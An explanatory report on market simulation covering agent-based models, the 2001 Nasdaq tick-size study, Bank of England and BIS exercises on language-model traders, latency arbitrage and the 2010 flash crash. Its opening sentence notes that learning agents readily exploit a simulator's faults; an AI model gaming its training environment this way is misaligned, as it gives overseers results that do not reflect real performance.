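The failure on successive returns matters most for training learning agents, since they readily exploit a simulator's faults. The reversed daily rhythm looks easier to fix. Vyetrenko and colleagues suggest requiring traders to close their positions by the end of the day, which would give them a reason to trade late. They doubt that fixed rules could produce herding, in which many traders act the same way at once, and think it would probably require agents that learn from one another's behaviour.

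A risk study depends above all on how the price responds to heavy buying or selling. *Get Real* includes a measure for this, although its experiments did not cover it. For each short interval, the imbalance of trade is

P = |buy volume − sell volume| / (buy volume + sell volume)

so 700 shares bought and 300 sold give P = 0.4. Researchers group intervals with a similar imbalance and fit a curve of the form αP^β to the average price move in each group. If β is 0.5, for example, four times the imbalance moves the price only twice as far.

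Newer simulators do better on this point. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) fitted the flow of orders, including its timing, directly to market data. When they added a slowly fading memory of recent trades, the simulated price responded to a large purchase much as real prices do. It rose by less and less as the buying went on, then fell partway back. Their simulator covers shares whose spread is usually close to the smallest price step the exchange allows. Because it models which orders arrive but not why traders send them, it is better suited to testing a trading strategy than to studying how traders would react to a new rule.

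A simulation can also pass the tests by copying its input data. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) used the same measures, which are now built into ABIDES, on a simulation that takes order-book data as an input. The paper notes that with a single learning trader in the market, testing the simulation's realism amounts to testing the realism of those data.

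### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Very different models can fit the same facts. Random traders were enough to produce fat tails in ABIDES. In *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (Outkin, 2019), fat tails appear in a simulated market with no explicit herding, even though changes in the share's true value follow a normal distribution. Outkin suggests that they may come from the spread, from traders' memories or from the way traders affect one another through the price. Other models produce fat tails by having investors imitate each other. A regulator who believed the imitation model would worry about investors who think alike rather than look at the trading rules, as Outkin's model would suggest. Fat tails alone are not enough to determine which model is right.

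Crashes are also too rare to calibrate against. Suppose one model implies a 1% chance of a crash each year and another implies 5%. The chance of ten years without a crash is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% in the first model and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% in the second, so a decade without a crash barely helps researchers choose between them. They can fit a model to the flash crash of May 2010 in great detail, but that is only one event.

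Using a simulation to test a new rule raises a further problem, which economists call the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy may no longer hold under another because people adapt. Outkin lists ways traders can make a forecast wrong: they can trade faster, leave the market, find strategies nobody foresaw, lobby the regulator or set up a rival trading venue. A model calibrated on behaviour under the old rule includes none of these responses unless its agents can change what they do.

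Language-model agents may do well on past data because their training data included what happened. EMARKETER's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes agents that JPMorgan built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic to divide money between assets. On historical data, the best agent beat both a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based method. If the models' training data covered the same years, however, it may have included information about which markets went up.

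The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, used a logic puzzle to show the effect of memory. According to Finextra's *LLMs display cognitive shortfalls*, GPT-4 solved the puzzle perfectly in its well-known wording but failed consistently when the testers changed the names and dates. Newer models reason far better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but they can still remember past prices from their training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by using events that happened after the training data ends or, as Lopez-Lira did, an invented share.

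Language models can also be poor substitutes for people. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) placed them in a type of laboratory market where human traders are known to produce bubbles and crashes, and the models generally priced the asset close to its fundamental value. A simulation that used them to represent human investors would probably understate the risk of a bubble. This objection does not apply when the simulated traders represent language-model traders, because researchers can run the same models that firms would use.

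Modellers accept much of this criticism but still think the models are useful. *Task-oriented machine learning surrogates for tipping points of agent-based models*, which studies a market of imitating investors, acknowledges that predicting real financial crises still needs research, but defends the models as a way to understand the mechanisms behind crises. This defence is reasonable as long as nobody treats the simulated probability of a crash as a measurement.

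Some modellers test whether their models can predict, which is harder than matching statistics. Fievet and Sornette fed real prices to simple simulated traders and tested whether the traders could beat an investor who bought and held the Nasdaq Composite index. They found significant predictive power over 20 years of data. Borsos and colleagues cite a model of the Austrian economy whose forecasts compete with those of standard economic models on data it was not fitted to. These results counter the claim that such models cannot predict anything, but they do not solve the problem of rare crashes.

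The usual reply to the Lucas critique is to let the agents adapt. Vyetrenko and colleagues describe an approach associated with the computer scientist Michael Wellman, in which researchers run tens of thousands of simulations and adjust the traders' strategies until no trader could do better by changing its own. The researchers then measure how the market behaves. Repeating the process under a new rule lets the traders respond to it, although they can choose only from strategies that the researchers supply or that a learning program finds.

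### The Nasdaq tick-size study

Few simulated markets have had their predictions tested against real events. One was tested in March and April 2001, when the American stock market Nasdaq reduced its tick size, the smallest amount by which prices can differ, from 1/16 of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. The consulting firm BiosGroup had already built a simulation of Nasdaq to predict the effects of the change. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the model, which Outkin worked on with Vincent Darley and others.

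The model simulated one stock whose fundamental value changed randomly, and its investors included value and momentum traders much like those in ABIDES. Its market makers could learn from experience, in some cases by Q-learning. When a trader went bankrupt, the program could replace it with one that used a new strategy. Nasdaq supplied audit-trail data, rarely available to researchers, that identified the market maker in each trade. The team first fitted the model to overall statistics such as trade sizes and volumes, and then to the behaviour of individual market makers. For some fairly simple strategies, the match was 60 to 70% precise.

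The team was particularly interested in what it called parasitic strategies. Suppose a pension fund bids $20.00 for 50,000 shares. A trader who wanted to get ahead of the fund had to bid $20.0625 with the old tick, but only has to bid $20.01 with the new one. If the price then rises, the trader profits. If it looks likely to fall, the trader can sell to the fund at $20.00 and lose only a cent a share. In simulations with many such traders, prices strayed further from the true value as the tick became smaller.

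*Validation* (2007), a chapter of Darley and Outkin's book on the project, compares the predictions with what happened, and Outkin later summarised the comparison. Two other accounts provide a partial check. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* gives figures from Nasdaq's report to its regulator soon after the change. *Securities Markets* (2005), by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, compares trading from 2000 to 2004.

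| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| Price discovery gets worse | Strong but indirect evidence, according to Outkin |
| Volume rises by 15 to 600% | Up 1% soon after the change (PLANSPONSOR) |
| Effect on investors' wealth is unclear | Not all types of investor gained, according to Outkin; average costs fell for small and large investors (GAO) |
| Market makers' strategies change abruptly | Confirmed, according to Outkin |
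| Spreads cluster more often at certain values | Nasdaq found significant clustering of quotes (Outkin) |
| Parasitic strategies become more effective | More traders stepped ahead of customers' orders (Outkin); large investors displayed fewer big orders for fear of this (GAO) |

In his 2019 slides, Outkin counts five of the six predictions as correct. He does not name the exception, but it is presumably volume, which is missing from his 2012 list of successes. This count is somewhat generous because a prediction that the effect on wealth would be unclear is hard to refute, and the team had already seen an abrupt change of strategy in data from 1997, when Nasdaq cut the tick from 1/8 to 1/16 of a dollar. The prediction about parasitic strategies is much more impressive because the team identified a specific mechanism in advance and the GAO's interviews with investors later supported it.

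Investors were harmed less than a regulator might have expected from the simulation. According to Vyetrenko and colleagues, spreads widened in some of the Nasdaq simulations when the tick was reduced. When the tick was reduced in the real market, the average quoted spread fell by 50.8% in Nasdaq's study, and by 68%, from 16.96 to 5.39 cents, in the GAO's sample of Nasdaq shares. Large investors' trading costs fell by 30 to 53%, partly because they adapted by splitting their orders and trading on electronic venues. The GAO warns that falling share prices and the growth of electronic trading may also have contributed to these changes.

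A separate simulation estimated the size of the effect less accurately. *Tick size and spreads* reproduced the fall in the average spread after the 1997 change, and the paper treats this as strong confirmation that the method is reliable. The same method estimated the effect of the 2001 change at between a 2.82% rise and a 15.51% fall. Nasdaq measured a fall more than three times as large as the largest estimate, so closely matching the effect of one rule change did not make the method accurate for the next.

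### Simulation at central banks

Central banks now use agent-based models to study much more than stock markets. Borsos and colleagues cite work from 24 central banks and seven other public institutions. They count most network models and system-wide stress tests as agent-based, so not all of it resembles ABIDES. Payment systems were among the earliest subjects, and more than 90 central banks have licensed a payment simulator from the Bank of Finland. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, financial stability became the main subject.

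Researchers have used several of these models to test rules that would be risky or slow to try in practice. In a model of investors who borrow to buy assets, a researcher at Austria's central bank found that banning short selling (the sale of borrowed shares) made prices less volatile but extreme losses more likely. A transaction tax had roughly the opposite effect, reducing crashes but increasing volatility. Results from a Bank of England model of corporate bond funds suggest that the market copes better with a shock if investors withdraw their money over a longer period. Other teams have built order-book models of flash crashes. Using one of these, researchers at the US Office of Financial Research found that the best early warnings came from detailed order data, which usually only exchanges and regulators can see.

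The housing models are the closest to a full-scale copy of a real market. Hungary's central bank simulates all four million households in the country and the entire housing stock, and can test lending limits region by region. Nobody could model a stock market this way from public data, because investors' holdings and strategies are mostly confidential. Most of the work in the survey is by individual economists and does not represent their banks' official policy.

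### Asking real firms instead of simulating them

A central bank can ask firms how they would behave in a crisis instead of guessing. The Bank of England (2024) did this in its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which presented around 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms with an imaginary crisis lasting ten business days. In the scenario, geopolitical tension raises British government bond yields by 1.15 percentage points, a hedge fund defaults, and companies have to pay much more to borrow than governments do.

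In the first round, which began in November 2023, the firms worked out their losses and reported what they would do each day. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market, and found that the firms' plans conflicted. Many investors expected to borrow more cash against their bonds, but the banks did not intend to lend it. In the second round, the Bank changed the scenario to reflect the firms' combined actions, with a larger shock to corporate bonds and tighter lending, and asked the firms to reconsider.

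By the end, investors other than banks had faced demands for about £94 billion of extra collateral to cover losses and risks on their positions. The government bond market coped, though banks would soon have stopped buying if sales had continued. The sterling corporate bond market suddenly became illiquid because firms wanted to sell much faster than others were willing to buy. No single firm could have foreseen this from its own stress test, because each firm's losses depended on what the others sold.

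The Bank stresses that the exercise is not a forecast, and its results depend on the starting date. The firms used their positions of 31 October 2023, when hedge funds lent more cash than they borrowed in the market for loans secured on government bonds. During 2024 the funds became large borrowers, which would change how a shock affected them. The firms also reported only what they intended to do, and might act differently under real pressure.

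The exercise is even less informative about fast trading. The Bank deliberately left out some of the complexity of very high-frequency markets, and it consulted non-bank trading firms without making them full participants. Prices responded to the firms' combined decisions only once, between the two rounds, whereas in ABIDES they can respond after every order. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) describes a second exercise, which also has two rounds and concerns private markets, where assets change hands slowly.

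### Project Logos

The Bank of England is using simulation to study the risks from AI traders. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank told the committee that its tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

On 4 June 2026, the BIS launched a project on this question with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes an agent-based market in which simulated asset managers divide their money between investments. Some managers follow fixed rules, and others are language models. Researchers will observe how the language models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and will compare their decisions with those of the rule-based managers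 under controlled conditions.

The BIS is concerned that many financial firms may come to depend on the same few language models and therefore make similar decisions. Through this project, it wants to find out what causes such correlated behaviour, whether it amplifies a shock when markets are under stress, and which interventions change it. It plans to deliver a working prototype and a report on the simulation's design, the experiments and the behaviour observed. By early December 2026, it had published no findings from the project.

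The rule-based managers are an essential control, since investors can all sell together just because they received the same bad news. The value of the comparison depends on which rules the managers follow. If ten managers all sell after a 10% loss, they sell at once, and almost any group of language models will look diverse beside them. The same language models may appear to herd when compared with managers whose limits range from 5% to 20%, because those managers sell in stages. The prompts matter just as much, as Lopez-Lira's experiment suggests, and so does the number of different models. Results for one type of AI may not apply to another, since an experiment with fund investors by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found systematic differences between language models and Q-learning agents.

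The launch documents do not name the language models or explain how the managers' trades will move prices. If trades do not move prices, the simulation could show that managers make the same choices, but not whether one manager's sales push others to sell. Portfolio managers also usually decide over days or weeks, so Project Logos is better suited to studying shared mistakes than to studying microsecond races between fast trading programs.

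## What speed itself changes: races between machines

A trader that acts a few microseconds before its rivals can make money without knowing anything they don't. The usual method is latency arbitrage, trading against an outdated price before the trader who posted it can change it. Trading firms have paid for microwave links, ocean cables and specialised chips to win these races. Economists disagree about how much the races cost everyone else.

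### How a stale offer becomes a profit

Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, East and West, and both show a best bid of $100.00 and a best offer of $100.01. A large buyer then pushes up the price on East, where the best bid becomes $100.04. On West, a market maker is still offering 500 shares at $100.01.

1. Several fast firms see the new price in the East at almost the same moment, and so does the market maker.
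2. Each firm sends the West an order to buy 500 shares at $100.01. The market maker sends a cancellation.
3. The exchange in the West handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades.
4. If a firm's order comes first, the firm buys at $100.01, sells in the East at $100.04 and earns 500 × $0.03 = $15. The market maker has sold its shares for $15 less than they were worth.

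Everyone in this race has the same public information. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes the race to the design of the exchange, which treats time as continuous and processes orders one at a time. Somebody wins the $15 even if all competitors are equally fast, so each has a reason to buy slightly faster equipment.

Market makers pass the cost of losing races on to ordinary investors. A market maker that is one of five equally fast competitors cancels its quote in time in one race out of five and loses $15 in each of the other four, an average loss of $12 per race. If it sells 10,000 shares to ordinary investors between races, it has to charge them 0.12 cents more per share to break even.

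### Wah and Wellman's two exchanges

Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman simulated a market in which the delay comes from the public price feed. American exchanges report their best prices to a central processor, which publishes the country's best bid and offer after a short delay. Wah, Barr and colleagues (2013) sent the study to the American futures regulator with a letter calling for a change in how exchanges match orders.

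The simulation has 250 random traders, much like Gode and Sunder's, split evenly between two exchanges. A trader arrives every 13 to 14 milliseconds on average, with a private value for the share, and places a single order for one unit. The order goes to the trader's own exchange unless the public feed shows that it would trade immediately at a better price on the other. An arbitrageur sees both exchanges instantly. The researchers varied the feed's delay from zero to one second and ran each setting 200 times. They also ran the same orders through a single exchange for comparison.

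In one worked example, the public feed shows a best bid of 104 and a best offer of 110. A seller offers a share at 105 on the first exchange. Before the feed updates, a buyer arrives who will pay 109. The feed still shows 110, so the buyer's order goes to the second exchange and waits there. The arbitrageur buys at 105, sells at 109 and keeps 4, which the buyer would have saved if the feed had been current.

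The arbitrageur reduced the total gains from trade, even counting its own profits. The loss comes from who trades with whom, since the profits themselves only move money between traders. Suppose buyer A values the share at 110 and seller B's cost is 105, and they are on different exchanges. The arbitrageur immediately buys from B and sells to A, for a joint gain of 5. Seller C, whose cost is 90, arrives a moment later and can then trade only with buyer D, who values the share at 95, for another 5. Without the arbitrageur, A might have waited and traded with C, for a gain of 20 instead of the combined 10.

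For the same reason, two exchanges without an arbitrageur did better than a single exchange. Adding an arbitrageur widened spreads but cut waiting times by up to 30 milliseconds. It also brought prices closer to the fundamental value and had no significant effect on volatility.

These results are weak evidence of how large the problem is in a real market. According to the letter, the real feed's delay is a matter of milliseconds, and Wah and Wellman chose settings that would produce plenty of arbitrage. Their market also has no market makers and only one arbitrageur, so it contains no races. The results therefore cover the harm from badly matched trades but not the losses that make market makers widen their spreads.

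The conclusions also depend on how the ordinary traders behave. *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets* (Duffin and Cartlidge, 2019) rebuilt the model and found that its results changed with the profit margin the random traders asked for. With Cliff's adaptive traders, which adjust their margins to the market, in place of the random ones, the main finding reversed and the arbitrageur made the divided market more efficient.

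A later version of the model, in *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets* (Wah and Wellman, 2016), let traders return to the market and adapt their strategies to one another. The arbitrageur again reduced the gains from trade. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce this version and traced much of the outcome to a rule that the original article covers in two sentences. Under this rule, a trader accepts the displayed price if it offers a large enough share of the profit the trader wanted.

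The replicators programmed the rule in two ways. In their own interpretation, traders check both their own exchange and the public feed, and bid exactly the displayed price. In the interpretation taken from code that Wellman's group had released, traders check only their own exchange and bid the full amount the share is worth to them. A stale feed can then divert such a bid to the other exchange, where the arbitrageur takes the profit. The table gives average gains in one of the three simulated settings, with 24 traders and a feed delay of 100 time steps in the two-exchange markets.

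| Market | Original article | Replicators' reading | Rule from released code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 10,383 | 10,425 | 10,425 |
| Two exchanges, no arbitrageur | 10,373 | 12,353 | 10,165 |
| Two exchanges with arbitrageur: investors | 5,919 | 11,087 | 4,886 |
| Two exchanges with arbitrageur: arbitrageur | 3,487 | 477 | 4,279 |

In all three columns, investors lose when an arbitrageur joins a divided market. In the replicators' reading, they still do better than on a single exchange, but in the other two columns they lose about half their gains. Two versions of one line of code would therefore give opposite advice to a regulator deciding whether to merge exchanges. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues note that the SEC, the US stock market regulator, considers existing market simulations too immature to guide its policy.

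### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Aquilina and colleagues studied 43 trading days in 2015, using exchange messages that show the losers of a race as well as the winner. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the second message came too soon to be a response to the first. The fastest firms needed 29 microseconds to react to a message from the exchange, and the exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to produce one.

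| Measure, FTSE 100 shares unless stated | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 |
| Average gap between first winner and first loser, all shares | 79 microseconds |
| Time taken up by races, per share per day | 0.043 seconds |
| Share of trading volume that took place in races | 22% |
| Average prize per race, all shares | about £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms, all shares | 82% |
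| Races won by a cancellation, all shares | about 10% |

So over a fifth of the trading in Britain's largest companies took place in a twentieth of a second a day. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but the exchange's own computers took slightly longer to pass it along.

The races cost 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all other trading, or 53 pence on a trade of £10,000. Traders paid an average spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. They estimate that the races cost £60 million a year in Britain and around $5 billion a year for shares worldwide (between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion). Earlier findings varied far more, and Duffin and Cartlidge cite both an estimate of $21 billion a year and one study's argument that latency arbitrage is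 not a meaningful source of profit.

The British figures are the best available because they come from real races, but the 17% was calculated, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that market makers would pass on all their savings. The global total assumes that other stock markets resemble London's in 2015. Real races are also riskier than simulated ones, since about a fifth would have lost the winner money within a second.

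Slower traders bear much of the cost. The six leading firms did about 80% of the taking in races, but they had also supplied 42% of the orders taken, so fast firms often profit at one another's expense.

### What investors gain from fast traders

In 2014, Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan published the best-known evidence in favour of fast traders. Their Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 identified the trades of high-frequency firms. When these firms bought or sold at the prices on offer, they tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors, which improved price discovery.

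Joel Hasbrouck and Gideon Saar, cited by Wah and Wellman, linked very fast activity on Nasdaq to narrower spreads, deeper order books and lower short-term volatility. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading made markets cheaper to use, but most of the improvement seems to have come before the late 2000s, when firms still competed over milliseconds.

These findings are compatible with a costly race because they measure a different effect. Suppose human dealers used to charge a spread of 10 basis points, competition between machines has cut it to 3, and races account for 0.5 of those 3. Fast trading has then saved investors 7 basis points, which is the effect measured by studies that compare machines with people. A better exchange design could save investors another 0.5, which is what the London study estimates.

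A firm that snaps up a stale offer corrects the price, so a study of price discovery counts the trade in the firm's favour. But the market maker was trying to correct the same price and arrived microseconds later. Getting the right price 79 microseconds sooner doesn't help a pension fund make a better decision. In Wah and Wellman's simulation, the arbitrageur made prices more accurate but left traders as a whole worse off.

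### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Exchanges would no longer rank orders by exact arrival time.

In the earlier example, the market maker in the West would have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. If it missed the news, the fast firms would have to outbid one another, because none could win by arriving first. One might offer $100.02 and the next $100.03, until the price came close to $100.04 and the market maker lost almost nothing. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe this as a move from competing on speed to competing on price. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only when news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval. With an interval of 100,000 microseconds, the chance of that is 1 in 10,000.

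Wah and Wellman tested batch auctions in their simulation. To make the test hard, they assumed that a gain lost 45% of its value for every second a trader waited. A single exchange with batch auctions still produced larger gains than two continuous exchanges with an arbitrageur when the interval between auctions was 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, but not when it was one second. Batch auctions lowered spreads and volatility, but orders took longer to trade and prices were further from the fundamental value, so the auctions slowed price discovery.

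Duffin and Cartlidge found that batch auctions made the market less efficient when traders were adaptive. A likely reason is that auctions prevent bad matches, which random traders make often but adaptive traders mostly avoid by holding out for a better price. Duffin and Cartlidge also describe a simulation by Wah, Hurd and Wellman in which traders could choose between a continuous exchange and one with frequent auctions. Slow traders generally did better in the auctions and moved there when fast traders preyed on them.

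There is little evidence from real exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange opens each day with an auction, so the technology is no obstacle. When the Tel Aviv exchange replaced a single daily auction with a mixture of auctions and continuous trading, liquidity improved, according to a 1997 study that Wah and Wellman cite. This is evidence against holding one auction a day, but hardly against holding ten a second. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020, the opposite of the change reformers want.

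The practical objections concern the switch from continuous trading to auctions. A trader who buys shares in an auction and hedges on a continuous exchange has to wait a tenth of a second to learn whether the purchase went through, while prices elsewhere keep moving. An exchange that switched alone could lose customers. Exchanges also earn money from the race by selling fast connections and data feeds. In their letter, Wah and colleagues support auctions but do not ask regulators to require them, because too little is known about the costs.

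### Deliberate delays

A speed bump is a delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages. The American exchange IEX holds them for 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through a coil of optical fibre. This protects orders whose price IEX itself adjusts to follow the wider market. Suppose a price changes elsewhere, a fast firm's order reaches IEX 200 microseconds later, and IEX receives the new price 250 microseconds after the change. The firm's order is held until 550 microseconds after the change, and by then IEX has updated the price. The delay doesn't protect a market maker's ordinary limit order, because the market maker's cancellation is held for as long as the fast firm's purchase.

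Other exchanges have tried to protect market makers directly by delaying only the orders that would trade immediately. With such a delay, the market maker in the West could be a millisecond slower than its rivals and still cancel in time. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed one in 2016 and Cboe's EDGA exchange did so in 2019, according to Aquilina and colleagues. The SEC rejected the EDGA plan in 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the plan treated traders fairly.

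Critics worry that one-sided delays make displayed offers unreliable. When an investor sends matching orders to several exchanges, market makers behind the speed bump have time to see the purchases elsewhere and withdraw their offers. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted certain orders from market makers. *The Value of a Millisecond*, by Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, found that market makers on Alpha became better able to avoid losing trades, while trading conditions across the Canadian market got worse. An exchange can thus protect its own market makers partly by shifting losses to other exchanges. A batch auction gives market makers less opportunity to withdraw in this way, because it treats all orders within an interval alike.

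Most of this debate is about cost, but Budish and colleagues told the American futures regulator that auctions would also make markets more stable. Market makers with less to fear from races would offer more shares, and a deeper order book makes very small, very fast crashes less likely.

### Price jumps below human reaction time

Such events are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), the preprint of an article published in 2013, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a jump when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, at least a dozen per trading day across the market. Crashes and upward spikes were about equally frequent, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

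The paper's main claim is that the jumps follow a different pattern once they are too fast for people to react to. The sizes of jumps that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that doubling the size always divides the number of cases by the same factor. As Johnson and colleagues included shorter jumps, this pattern broke down, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. The figure for crashes is roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that people and machines set prices together above this threshold, and that the market enters an "all-machine phase" below it.

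The paper's explanation is crowding. In its model, traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies, where *m* is the number of recent price moves they consider. Programs that must act within milliseconds have to be simple, so *m* is small and many traders use the same strategy. With m = 3 there are only 16 strategies, and the paper's lower formula gives price swings with a standard deviation of about 14.4 for 100 traders and 28.8 for 200. With m = 9 there are 1,024 strategies, and doubling the number of traders from 100 to 200 raises the standard deviation only from 9.5 to 12.7.

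However, the data do not show who was trading, so the link to machines rests on a match between two timescales. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out other explanations may require knowing who the traders were. Their model shows that crowding could produce such jumps, but not whether it produced the ones in the data.

Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon offered a rival explanation in 2012, based on American order-routing rules. An exchange normally may not fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. A trader can have it do so anyway by using an intermarket sweep order and taking the best prices on the other exchanges at the same time. The rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the worse prices behind it.

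Suppose the East and the West each have a bid for 100 shares at $50.00. The West's next bid is for 1,000 shares at $49.99, while the East has only a dozen small bids that run down to $49.50. A trader in a hurry sells 100 shares in the West and sweeps the rest through the East. The price in the East falls by 1% in a dozen steps within a few milliseconds, although the bid for 1,000 shares at $49.99 is still open in the West. This would count as an ultrafast crash, and one impatient seller, who could be a person, is enough to cause it. Golub and his co-authors attributed the small crashes they studied mainly to aggressive use of these sweep orders in a market divided among many exchanges.

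More recent data also point to thin order books. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares and counted 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 jumps hit American Airlines on one day, during a short squeeze (when people who have bet against a share rush to buy it back), so the increase is not good evidence that markets are becoming more fragile.

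The jumps clustered just after the market opened and just after it closed, when fewer orders are waiting. Spreads began to widen before the jumps, and the largest moves tended to involve small amounts of trading. In an earlier study of 2007 and 2008, the same research group found that 60% of the jumps were each triggered by a single large market order. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that cancelled orders leave gaps in the book and that the next market order moves the price across them, whether a person or a program sent it. They had no full order-book records, so they could not observe the gaps forming.

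This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea of a separate machine phase, but fast traders may still be partly responsible. They can cancel their orders faster than anyone else, and the threat of losing races gives them a reason to do so. It remains doubtful that machines reacting to one another cause most sub-second jumps. Investigators had far more detailed records for the much larger flash crash of May 2010.

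### People and robots in one market

John Cartlidge and Dave Cliff looked for Johnson's two phases in laboratory experiments reported in 2012 and 2013. People traded by computer in the same small market as robot traders, and the researchers varied how quickly the robots could respond.

In a market with equal numbers of people and robots, about half of all trades should pair a person with a robot if everyone trades with everyone else. When the robots reacted faster than people could, there were fewer of these mixed trades than full mixing would produce. People and robots each traded more among themselves, although all of them used the same order book. Cartlidge and Cliff tentatively described this as the first evidence from a controlled experiment for the transition that Johnson's group had proposed. Duffin and Cartlidge summarise related experiments, which found that fast traders also made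 the market less efficient.

The laboratory markets were small and their robots fairly simple, whereas a real exchange has thousands of participants with many different speeds. The experiments do support one part of Johnson's theory, that people drop out of the fastest trading even when no rule excludes them. They offer much less support for the other part, because robots can trade mostly among themselves without making prices jump.

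## How selling feeds on itself in a flash crash

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in price followed by a quick recovery. In the best-documented case, on 6 May 2010, a leading American stock index futures contract lost more than 5% in under five minutes and regained most of it within half an hour. Investigators had records identifying the account behind every trade in the contract.

The future was the E-mini, which trades on a single electronic exchange in Chicago. One contract gains or loses $50 for every point the S&P 500 share index moves, and it was worth about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because when the market falls, it earns on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares.

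### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the CFTC (the futures regulator) and the SEC wrote jointly and released that September. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were already struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010).

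At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target each minute was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought contracts and sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market.

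By 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and began to reduce that position. Few long-term buyers appeared, so the fast traders increasingly sold to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The report compares this to passing a hot potato. The waiting buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

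At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this safeguard protects against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. The pause began when such a chain was about to move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still send and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. The price steadied, then climbed, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

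Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, continued its steep decline. The company was defending its own product, but the timing supports its account.

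### The volume loop

A program that sells a fixed share of recent volume will sell faster if its own sales cause other people to trade. Let *V* be the volume that would have traded anyway, *S* the fund's sales and *s* its target share. Suppose each contract it sells causes *k* more trades as intermediaries pass the contract along. Total volume is then V + S + kS, and the fund's sales settle where

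S = s[V + (1 + k)S]

which gives

S = sV / [1 − s(1 + k)]

The sales take time to reach this level because the program bases them on the previous minute's volume. The table shows an invented example with s = 0.09 and other volume of 20,000 contracts a minute. That is somewhat below the average for the hour of the crash, when CME Group (2010) counted 1.6 million contracts, or about 27,000 a minute.

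| Extra trades per contract sold (k) | Sales in minute 1 | Sales in minute 3 | Level at which sales settle | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,977 | 1,978 (0.10V) | about 38 minutes |
| 5 | 1,800 | 3,297 | 3,913 (0.20V) | about 20 minutes |
| 10 | 1,800 | 5,346 | 180,000 (9V) | about 9 minutes |

In the last row, the fund runs out of contracts long before its sales could settle. If *k* is above about 10.1, the sales never settle. The target share matters as much as *k*. With *k* = 10, a fund that aimed for 5% of volume instead of 9% would end up selling only 0.11V.

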